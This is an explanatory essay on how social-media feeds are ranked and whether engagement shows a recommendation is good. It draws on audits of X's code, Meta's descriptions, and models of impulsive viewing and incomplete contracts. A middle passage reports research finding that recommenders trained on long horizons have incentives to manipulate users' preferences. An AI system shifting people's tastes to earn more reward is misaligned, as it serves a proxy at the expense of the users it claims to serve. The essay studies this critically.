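# Normative signals in recommender systems: judging whether a recommendation is good

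## How a feed is ranked, and what a normative signal is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Social networks, news apps, streaming services and online shops all use them. Unlike a search engine, which starts from a query, a recommender can offer users things they did not know to ask for. Most large social platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting on or sharing it, or spending time watching it.

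A normative signal is an input that represents a judgement of whether showing an item is good, rather than a prediction of what the user will do with it. Platforms already use some of these signals, and researchers inside and outside the companies think platforms could use more.

### From candidates to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so it is a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version released in 2025. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and others from accounts she doesn't, which it finds using models of users' interests and interactions. It removes duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts she has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that she will take each of 15 actions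 on each remaining post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities.

The code then multiplies the base score by further factors, for instance to lower the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Optional filters remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. The last stage mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

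Facebook follows much the same sequence. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, the system collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Other models make predictions about those posts, and the system orders them by a "relevance score", with some spacing so that one type of post does not fill the screen. In a longer description, Meta says that it uses over 100 prediction models and adds recommended posts from outside the user's connections, then advertisements, at the end of the process.

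### The value function

The step where the predictions become one number is the value function. In its simplest form it is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that action. The probabilities come out of a model trained on past behaviour. The weights are a choice by the company. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of this kind, though the full version often has hundreds of additional terms and context-dependent changes to the weights.

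An example with invented figures shows the arithmetic. Post A is an angry political clip. The model predicts a 0.05 probability that a certain user will like it, 0.08 that she will comment, and 0.40 that she will watch for a long time. Post B is a clear explainer on the same subject, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.30 for the same three actions. The platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 5 and a long watch at 1.

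Post A: (1 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.08) + (1 × 0.40) = 0.85

Post B: (1 × 0.08) + (5 × 0.02) + (1 × 0.30) = 0.48

The clip (A) ranks first with a lead of 0.37, most of which comes from the comment term. Lowering the weight on comments would not change the order. Even with that weight at zero, A scores 0.45 against B's 0.38, because the user is also more likely to watch it. To put B first by changing only the weight on likes, the platform would have to raise that weight above 13. Later adjustments can also change the order. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer read, the default factor for a post from an unfollowed account was 0.75, with another 0.75 if the post was a reply. The first factor would lower A's score to 0.64, which is still ahead of B's. Both together would lower it to 0.478, and B would rank first by a narrow margin, for reasons unrelated to the content of either post.

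For a long time, the real weights were hard to find. The 2025 release contained 30 weights, but all were set to a default of zero and the working values were held elsewhere. In August 2026, X published much more code, including the parameters for weighing signals (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*), but withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walkthrough of that code, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 40 times the weight of a like. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) also gives the last ratio. The walkthrough's writer used an AI tool to help read the repository, so its other figures deserve some caution.

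One of them is a weight of −234 on reporting a post. The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, and the formula doesn't count what other people have already done, so people who saw the weight were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for a predicted report to affect the score. If the model puts the chance of a report at 1 in 2,000 and the chance of a like at 1 in 20 (invented figures again), the report term is about −0.12 and the like term is 0.025, a ratio of under 5 to 1 in size.

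A platform that wants people to come back needs to know which weights have that effect, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate this. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but unobserved differences between users bias them. Companies also keep changing the weights. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like; according to the walkthrough's interpretation, it now counts 10 times as much.

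### Four meanings of "the platform maximises engagement"

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a day-long workshop with 18 participants representing seven large platforms and several research institutions. They sort what a platform can measure into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
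| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that does not depend on who views it and has a clear good or bad end | Informativeness, toxicity or spam score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about her own attitudes | Satisfaction, well-being |
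| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, mute a term, "see less like this" |

The paper counts pressing a "like" button as engagement rather than as use of a control. Pressing it will probably change the feed, as a control would, but a like is visible to other people and its effect on the feed is indirect. Controls differ from surveys in that they are always on the screen, whereas a platform puts survey questions to a small random sample of users.

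The paper distinguishes four levels at which any of these metrics can serve as an objective. A company goal is a total that a firm or team tries to raise, such as daily active users or revenue. A holdout goal covers six to twelve months of a team's work, and analysts measure it by comparing ordinary users with a holdout, a randomly chosen group who did not receive the team's new features. A launch test usually runs a week or two and informs the decision whether to release a single feature. The value function operates on one user and one item at a time, using predictions.

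The claim that a platform maximises engagement may therefore mean that its executives want total engagement as high as possible. It may also mean that a team earns credit for the engagement it adds over half a year relative to the holdout, that managers release a feature when clicks rise in a two-week test, or only that the formula adds up predicted clicks and likes. The last claim can be true while the first is false, if executives want daily users and think that ranking by predicted clicks will bring them back. The levels can also conflict, because a launch test judged on clicks may reject a change that serves the company goal. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, it reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

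### Why platforms rank this way

Platforms rank feeds mainly because people use ranked feeds more. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed, newest posts first, and compared them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, on average over three months. Users in Twitter's long-term chronological holdout, which began in 2016, had about 38% fewer impressions a day (an impression is one showing of one item). *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design themselves, dates the 38% figure to November 2021, five years after the holdout began.

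These effects are large by industry standards, but they don't isolate the effect of engagement prediction. The comparison groups saw the platform's full production ranking, which includes many terms besides predicted engagement, and most of the "chronological" groups also had some quality filters and diversity rules. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) explains that Twitter's ranked timeline could include posts from outside the user's network, such as those a followed account had liked, while the chronological one could not. Some of the 38% may therefore come from having more posts to choose from. The experiments also measured only viewers. If a whole platform went chronological and its users commented less, authors might post less too, and an experiment on a small share of viewers would miss that.

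The published numbers are also limited because they measure time spent and impressions, not retention. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking raises retention substantially, but they rely on what participants said about their own companies' experiments. There is little reason to doubt this conclusion, since many platforms reported the same result and many moved from chronological to engagement-ranked feeds, but outsiders cannot check the size of the effect.

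In newer evidence, ranking still seems to raise engagement on average, but less uniformly than the Facebook and Twitter figures suggest. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week field experiment that randomly assigned active X users to a chronological or a platform-ranked feed. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, while those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. One proposed explanation is that people followed new accounts while on the ranked feed and kept following them afterwards, so their chronological feed still showed posts from those accounts. In the paper's own modelling, giving everyone a chronological feed lowers engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average but raises it in about a third of the months.

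### What makes a signal normative

All of this evidence concerns how much people use a feed. The model predicts how likely she is to watch a post, but a better prediction would not settle whether the platform should show it to her. Even if the model's estimates for post A were perfect, and the platform knew she would watch the clip to the end and leave a furious comment, that would not establish whether showing it to her was good.

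The same thought experiment helps with borderline cases, because normative signals often reach the ranking formula as predictions too. Meta's systems learn from survey answers to estimate how likely a user is to find a post "worth your time". This estimate predicts her judgement of the post, so if it were perfect, the platform would know what she thinks of having seen it. A predicted report or press of "see less like this" falls between a prediction of behaviour and a prediction of judgement, because it concerns an action that usually conveys disapproval, though people also report posts to harm an opponent. The user-level survey is also a borderline case, because it records a judgement of the service as a whole. A platform can use it to evaluate a change to the ranking but cannot readily use it to choose between A and B.

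In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) doubt that designers can avoid the second question by removing harmful items and leaving the rest to engagement. A news recommender that must not promote false information still has to choose among many true stories, and an optimising system needs an objective to do so. If the designers don't specify what counts as "good", predicted engagement will become that objective.

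Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's ranked feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that agreed with them. This suggests that X's prediction of engagement was a poor stand-in for what these users said they cared about. It doesn't prove that users regretted seeing the posts, since people may have good reason to read what they disagree with.

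An answer to the second question can come from four sources. The first is the user, who can say whether the clip she watched was worth her time. The second is a quality standard that applies to the item whoever sees it, such as whether the clip's editing misrepresents what the politician said. The third is society, meaning the effects on people other than the viewer, including those who never open the app. A clip that she enjoys may still make her more hostile towards her neighbours. The fourth is outside norms of blame and law, where newspapers, advertisers, regulators or courts make the judgement and the platform has to anticipate it. For example, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August 2026 code contains a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law, and a comment above the code quotes the statute.

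Normative signals from different sources can contradict one another about the same item. Stray and colleagues describe a user whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, go against her expressed wish if research indicates that such videos harm people in her condition. Her rating of the videos and a clinician's would both be normative signals, and a ranking formula that used both would need a weight for each.

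## Whether clicks and viewing time show that a recommendation was good

A platform would need no separate normative signal if engagement already showed which recommendations were good. In a 2023 note, Cunningham reports that engineers often argue that engagement reveals a user's preferences and that judging quality on top of this is paternalistic. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and two colleagues make the milder claim that choosing to engage with content is a strong indication that people get real value from it. They add that news organisations rely on the same principle when they count views. Several of the four worked on Instagram's policies.

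Economists call this kind of inference, from what a person does to what she wants, revealed preference. Concluding from a click that a recommendation was good depends on three claims.

- What a person does with an item shows what she prefers.
- The preference it shows is the one that matters for her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her.
- Satisfying that preference makes the recommendation good.

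Edelman (2021) criticises revealed preference in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, but grants that as a source of information it is simple, robust, high-resolution and applicable everywhere, so any rival would have to match it on those points. A platform collects behaviour from every user on every item at almost no cost, and nobody at the company has to decide what users ought to like.

### What a click or a comment reveals

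Suppose the user from the earlier example watches the angry political clip and writes a furious reply. Once the clip was on her screen, she preferred answering it to scrolling past. But she never chose between a feed with the clip and a feed with the explainer in its place, which is the comparison that matters for ranking. She may enjoy a fight, or she may think somebody has to correct the clip and wish she had never seen it. Her reply looks the same in both cases, so the value function gives it the same weight. The platform could find out which is true by asking her, as researchers did with users in an audit of Twitter.

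Arcamona and colleagues mention that people sometimes engage with a post to let someone know they have seen it. For example, a user's like on her cousin's beach holiday photographs may be good evidence that she cares about her cousin but rather poor evidence that she wants to see more beach photographs.

Clicks on headlines that withhold the point have a separate defect. The reader clicks before knowing what is behind the headline, so the click records what the reader expected. Cunningham compares this to a market that sells apples only by how they look, where shoppers would end up with apples that look delicious but taste bland. He thinks the problem affects some content more than others. People can judge a joke or a picture on the spot, so their immediate reactions are a reasonable guide to its quality. But the important quality of a factual claim is whether it is true, and people can't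 see that when they click.

He adds a small model to explain why the problem persists. Honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines are disproportionately false. Readers learn to distrust headlines that seem too good, but they keep clicking because intriguing headlines are sometimes true. Clicks are still useful in this model because value to readers rises with engagement even as truthfulness falls. Readers do best when the platform ranks by both engagement and truthfulness.

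Viewing time corrects some of the shortcomings of clicks, because disappointed people leave. It is less useful for judging whether the content is true. A person can watch a false medical video to the end and feel well served, because watching it doesn't reveal that it is false.

Videos watched out of temptation are harder to classify, because the viewing does reveal a preference. Someone who meant to be asleep by eleven may be watching her fourth kitchen renovation video at midnight. She wanted to watch each video when it came up, but she also wanted to be asleep, and the viewing record shows only the first preference.

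### The impulsive and the reflective user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a mathematical model of this conflict. They introduce it with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping that the host would move it out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay. Any damage therefore comes from misreading behaviour, and would occur even if the platform did not care about profit.

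In the model, a user consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". She sees items one at a time, and four quantities describe her situation.

- **v̄**, the value, is the average benefit that her reflective self gets from an item while she is still interested.
- **W**, the outside option, is what she would gain by spending the time of one item on something else.
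- **q**, the span, is the probability after each item that her reflective self still wants more. Once that interest ends, further items bring her no benefit.
- **p**, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self. When it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

Her session has two phases. While her interest lasts, which is for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings her a net v̄ − W. After that she would like to go, but she can leave only when an item fails to tempt her impulsive self. This tail lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs her W per item. Adding the phases together gives

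expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, with an accurate idea of how the session will go. If the expected net value is below zero, she doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

Take invented figures of W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8, and let the platform gradually choose more moreish content.

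| Moreishness (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The user's sessions double in length while their value to her disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. If the feed becomes slightly more moreish than that, she quits. A platform that tracked session length would see it improve for months before one of its heaviest users abruptly left, which the paper calls going "cold turkey".

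Now suppose the platform had instead found content that held her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.875 with p still at zero. She would again view 8 items, but their net value to her would be 8, compared with 2 from the moreish feed. The platform cannot tell these two changes apart by session length alone.

A longer session can be worth less to the user even without temptation. With p = 0, she watches 2 items for a net value of 4 if the feed offers short instructional videos that solve her problem (v̄ = 3, q = 0.5), and 10 items for a net value of 3 if it offers a long series that solves it slowly (v̄ = 1.3, q = 0.9). According to one of the paper's theorems, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, either it is more moreish or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, or both.

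The best feed for a user may still include some moreish content, because people often enjoy on reflection the content that tempts them. If, in the first example, average value rises with moreishness (v̄ = 2 + p), the best feed for the user has a p of about 0.55. She views about 6 items for a net value of 6.5, compared with 5 when nothing tempts her. The most engaging feed has a p of about 0.9, and she views 14 or 15 items for no net value. Engagement is therefore a good guide until p reaches about 0.55 and a bad one beyond that. The paper also shows that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. These conditions may hold for some services, but they seem unlikely to hold for a feed that mixes news, friends, gossip and lectures.

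Some experiments could help a platform tell whether users keep watching out of interest or only because each clip leads to the next. If it inserts a suggested break, interested users will carry on while the others get a chance to leave, so many departures right after a break point to high moreishness. Autoplay removes a chance to leave, so if switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Offering more choices can also increase temptation. If each thumbnail independently has a 0.2 chance of tempting a user, the chance that at least one of five will is 0.67. Kleinberg and colleagues add that interpreting such results depends on the designer's understanding of how a feature affects people, which the data alone cannot provide.

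The model is theoretical and does not measure how moreish any real platform is. It also assumes that items are drawn independently from a fixed supply, which is not true of a personalised feed. More contestably, Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. *Understanding Online Choices, Preferences, and Welfare*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, relies on a similar distinction when it examines tools meant to make people's online choices more considered. But people can also be wrong on reflection. Someone may plan to watch improving documentaries, give in to a crime series, and have a better evening for it. Always favouring people's plans would therefore be a crude rule, as is always favouring what they click on or watch.

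### Whether satisfying a preference makes a recommendation good

A theory of recommendation has to say which preferences count and why. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field has no such theory. In their account, recommenders are usually said to estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend good items. They point out that this is a moral justification based on welfare consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how well off it leaves people. Here, being well off is measured by preference satisfaction. They argue that research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that most of it appeals vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders use real information about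 the preferences that matter for welfare.

Choice, preference and welfare can diverge in several ways. A person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so a woman who orders a useless supplement may want only to be healthy and wrongly believe it will help. Her preferences may also have little to do with her own welfare, as when she watches a distressing report from a war because she thinks she owes it to the victims. She might be right to watch it, and the recommendation might be good for reasons other than her own welfare.

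Some philosophers still think that welfare consists in satisfying the right kind of preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists and philosophers are justified in relying on theories that count only informed preferences, though it grants that these theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges. If that is right, the last of the three claims behind engagement ranking holds when limited to informed preferences. This is little help to a platform, because a click on a headline that withholds its point is a poorly informed choice, and the theory would not count it.

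Economists have tried to close the gap by correcting people's choices for mistakes and treating what remains as their true preferences, which is known as preference purification. Beck, in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, asks whether the idea of purified preferences makes sense at all. The procedure assumes that people have a settled set of preferences underneath their errors. It is not clear, for example, that there is a fact about how many kitchen renovations the midnight viewer truly wants to watch. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *Its time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech*, proposes a different measure, taken from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, and treats their observed behaviour as only a part of that. On this view, two users with identical viewing histories can be in very different positions if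 one could easily have found something else and the other could not.

Another difficulty is that a recommender can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Khosrowi and Beck list self-fulfilling prediction and feedback loops among the subjects of their paper. For example, a model might predict, on thin evidence, that a new user likes combat sports, and fill her feed with them. She watches some because they are what the feed offers, and acquires a taste for them. The model then records a correct prediction. Her preference is now real, and the platform may be satisfying it, but that does not show that the original prediction was right or that she is better off than if the model had predicted gardening.

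Recommender systems can manipulate users' preferences without anyone intending it. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that systems trained to maximise results over a long horizon have incentives to do this, because a user whose tastes have become easier to serve will yield more reward later. A longer horizon may thus make a system less focused on immediate clicks while increasing its incentive to manipulate. Some researchers have therefore proposed making systems short-sighted, but the paper finds that short-sighted systems can also shift preferences in systematic and undesirable ways.

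Changing someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. Teachers do it, and so does a friend who lends someone a jazz record. Preference satisfaction is an ambiguous test of whether a change is good, because a person may later approve of a change they would have regretted beforehand. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, approaches the question through authenticity, arguing that recommenders influence who people are and affect their capacity to be themselves. This standard is richer but harder to measure, and it is difficult to see how a platform would turn it into a weight in its ranking algorithm.

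### The defence from retention

Defenders of current practice can accept much of this criticism but reply that no large platform holds the position being criticised. Cunningham writes that platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up substantial engagement to increase it. He says teams often receive short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Most publicly traded platforms report one non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. Arcamona and colleagues likewise say that Instagram aims for "user value", which it assesses with research, surveys and users' activity, rather than for the longest possible time on the app. Although this is a company's description of its own aims, they do concede that relying heavily on engagement can favour short-term interests over people's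 "ideal" preferences and long-term satisfaction.

Retention resolves some of the hard cases. Readers who are repeatedly tricked by headlines will eventually open the app less often. Cunningham reports that Facebook's long-run retention rose in most experiments that demoted posts that fish for engagement and titles that withhold or exaggerate information, even though these posts attracted plenty of clicks. He estimates that engagement ranking raises long-run daily use by single-digit percentages, though outsiders cannot check this. The argument for using retention is that if people are free to leave but come back more often, they must be getting something from the app.

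An engineer on Netflix's recommender made a similar case in an online discussion of whether such systems serve their users' interests. The engineer wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a uniformly random selection, so in that basic sense the systems are already aligned with what users want. Netflix also earns money from subscriptions, not hours watched, so it has reason to offer what people will pay for. And if more people canceled because Netflix switched to recommending what they say they want, it would be unclear which preference was the true one.

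This last point is a fair challenge to the view that stated preferences settle the matter. The comparison with random selection is much weaker. Arcamona and colleagues estimate that watching everything on YouTube would take over 17,000 years, and a random draw from that would consist largely of videos about people the viewer has never met, in languages she doesn't speak. Nearly any ranking beats it, including rankings that serve her badly. Someone in the same discussion, who was trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended, proposed a slightly higher standard, that the user be better off because the recommender exists. A recommender could meet that standard even if another ranking would be better. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical model in which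 a small amount of randomness improves long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes, so even a recommender that is far better than random selection can benefit from some randomness.

Willingness to pay also has limits as evidence. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) recorded participants' preferences, then had them make choices with the help of personalised recommendation algorithms. When choosing between two algorithms, participants were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain. Their choices therefore showed which algorithm was better more reliably than how much better it was.

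Even a platform that wants to retain users has to rank posts by something other than retention because, as Cunningham notes, nobody can directly observe how much a single post contributes to it. The platform's most plentiful signals are predicted clicks and comments.

### Habit and the meaning of coming back

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that the expected net value of a session is not negative, but not how far above zero it is. In the table above, that value falls from 5 to 2 as moreishness rises from 0 to 0.75, yet the user keeps coming back throughout, so a count of active users would not reveal her loss.

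Across a population, the number of items viewed carries some information, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With the same figures and a moreishness of 0.8, a user whose outside option is worth 1 per item stays and views 9 items, while anyone whose outside option is worth more than about 1.11 gives up the app. Longer sessions among fewer users are therefore a warning sign, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for that pattern. Other researchers try to infer value from several behaviours at once. But people with the best alternatives leave first, and those who remain may stay because they have few good alternatives.

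Someone who opens an app out of habit whenever she waits for a lift has not considered whether the session will be worthwhile, so her visit no longer guarantees that it is. Suppose the user in the table opens the app out of habit at a moreishness of 0.9, where she would otherwise choose to stay away, and leaves as soon as her reflective self gets the chance. She views 10 items on average, at a net loss of about 2.9, and the platform records a daily active user with a session as long as the longest in the table. This example goes beyond the published model, though Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which posts embedded in other sites reach people who never decided to visit the platform.

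Habits can still be useful. People check the weather or practise Spanish on the bus by habit, and may have set up the routine so that they don't have to decide each morning. But a useful habit and a regretted one produce the same record of visits. Moreishness is also narrower than the addiction that plaintiffs in American lawsuits accuse platforms of causing, because formal models of addiction include how past use changes the value of future use.

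Telling habitual use from beneficial use requires evidence about what happens when the habit is interrupted. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is evidence against the idea that daily use proves daily benefit, although happiness is only one part of welfare, and someone might reasonably accept a little less of it to stay informed. If more people choose to limit their use, for example by adding break reminders to their feeds, while a platform is raising engagement, the extra engagement is probably not doing them much good.

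People may also return without any lapse of self-control. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, discusses Slee's use of game theory to describe how everyone can choose freely and still end up worse off, because each person's best option depends on what the others do. A student might prefer that her whole class abandon an app and still open it every day because her classmates make their plans there. She would look like a satisfied user in retention data. An experiment that paid only her to stay away might appear to confirm this, because she would be worse off leaving alone.

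## What a human recommender takes into account and a ranking model is not told

Clicks, viewing time and return visits leave out much of what a person would consider before making the same recommendation. People who lend a friend a book usually know why they chose it and what would make it a bad choice, whereas a ranking model has only its predictions and the weights on them. Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar gap in contracts, which rarely list everything both sides care about, and their explanation of why contracts work anyway helps to show what a ranking formula lacks.

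### Why incomplete contracts work

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A reward function is a formula that scores what an AI system does, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. The ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. In practice people can't write one, because they can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't check. Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means that he must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

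Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward that depends only on the boxes it moves. When a vase of water later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A person paid for each box, with no instructions about vases, would walk around it. She would expect that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers say that her contract contains implied terms, which are unwritten obligations supplied by law and custom.

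She knows more than a rule against breaking vases. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will mind if she breaks the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, she should probably go around it. She can handle these cases because she can predict what the people around her would condemn, and she can ask a lawyer when she is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to learn to predict what a community would judge wrongful, and to count that prediction against an action. They consider building a list of norms into machines as impossible as writing a complete contract.

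Learning norms differs from learning what individuals prefer, because a norm is a pattern in the behaviour of a group. A platform could know exactly what each user wanted to watch and still not know which recommendations its users would collectively condemn.

### The ranking formula as a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield briefly apply their argument to Facebook. When an employer cannot specify everything that matters in a job, economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm" to the worker, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. For Facebook's news feed, this would mean giving the algorithm the whole range of values that users, advertisers and others care about, instead of click rates. The paper doesn't explain how to do this. Its argument extends naturally to librarians, pharmacists and newspaper editors, who are among the closest human equivalents of a recommender system,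 though the paper doesn't discuss them.

The value function in the earlier example gave 1 for a like and 5 for a comment, much as the worker's contract pays by the box. Platforms add terms when something goes wrong. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found that large platforms had modified their recommenders by a common procedure. Designers notice a problem such as clickbait, usually train a model to recognise it from labelled examples, and adjust the ranking. They deal with problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and are most likely to notice those that affect people like themselves. A fix can also cause a new problem. For example, replacing clicks with time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

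People who recommend things for a living can often foresee how a recommendation might go wrong. A pharmacist asks who the medicine is for and what else that person takes. A librarian who is asked for a book about the Holocaust wants to know whether the reader is nine or nineteen. Before an editor puts a crime story on the front page, she considers how sure she is of the facts and how the story will affect the victim's family. All three also know that they may have to defend their choice to an angry parent or a professional body.

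### What a log of clicks leaves out

Human recommenders use information about a particular item, shown to a particular person, in particular circumstances. A log of clicks lacks at least five kinds of this information.

A human recommender can consider why an item is good or bad, which a ranking model is not told. A librarian who knows that a reader loved a war novel for its letters home can suggest a collection of letters. If she knew only that he had finished it, she might give him another novel full of battles. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about football posts, which may help friends arrange an evening together or may just report the scores. The log records a like on either kind of post in the same way.

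The log also doesn't record how serious a mistake would be. A dull joke wastes ten seconds, while a video that gives the wrong dose of a fever medicine for infants could kill a child, yet the log may record a complete view of each. Severe harm often appears later and elsewhere. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that harmful content produces engagement immediately, but lost users, damage to reputation and regulatory penalties only after a delay. A pharmacist who had once handed out the wrong dose would probably remember the mistake, but standard safety methods penalise similar content only for a while after the harm becomes known. The system may then repeat the mistake when the same conditions return, which the paper calls "replay".

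A user's history contains much more about what she has done than about her situation. It may show that she watches videos of poker tournaments, but not that she is trying to stop gambling. The same behaviour can also mean different things for different people. Stray and colleagues note that if older users read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate their satisfaction.

The data a ranking model receives usually contains nothing about the people a recommendation affects other than the viewer. If 400 pupils watch a humiliating clip of a classmate, the log shows 400 views and nothing about the classmate. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues mention driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods, whose residents may never have used the app.

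Ranking models commonly use some context, such as the time of day and the video now playing, but they may have no record of the circumstances that make a video a good or bad choice at that moment. A documentary about plane crashes is a reasonable suggestion on most evenings, but a poor one the evening before the viewer flies or while her town is waiting for news of a missing aircraft.

Stray and colleagues describe an editorial theory that a reader should see a news story if she has expressed interest in the topic, if the events affect her life, or if she has an opportunity to help someone. Her clicks are some evidence of the first condition but little evidence of the other two. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had effectively translated such ideas into algorithmic terms.

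### A diet video and the viewer it harms

A video about eating very little may be useful to someone preparing for an operation, mildly interesting to most people, and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Suppose 1,000 people would watch it, and it is worth −50 units to each of the 10 who have an eating disorder and 1 unit to each of the other 990 (these figures are invented). Showing it to everyone gives a total of 490, and showing it to nobody gives 0. Showing it only to the 990 gives 990, but a platform can't do this with a single score for all viewers, however carefully it sets that score. If the 10 are the keenest viewers of diet videos, as they may be, a model that ranks by predicted engagement will place the video highest in their feeds.

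A pharmacist could ask about an eating disorder, but a platform would have to infer it from behaviour. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is possible. The inference would sometimes be wrong, and when it was right, the platform would hold medical information the user had never disclosed. Stray and colleagues suggest that giving users control over such inferences might reconcile privacy with useful recommendations, but someone with an active eating disorder may be among the least likely to agree to them.

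Another approach, which requires no diagnosis, is to limit how much of this material accumulates in anyone's feed. Singh, Halpern and colleagues made an early attempt in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (2020), using reinforcement learning, a kind of training that takes account of a whole sequence of recommendations. As Stray and colleagues describe it, the method penalises the system for the average proportion of "unhealthy" items in the histories of the users most exposed to them. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies this measure as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst cases.

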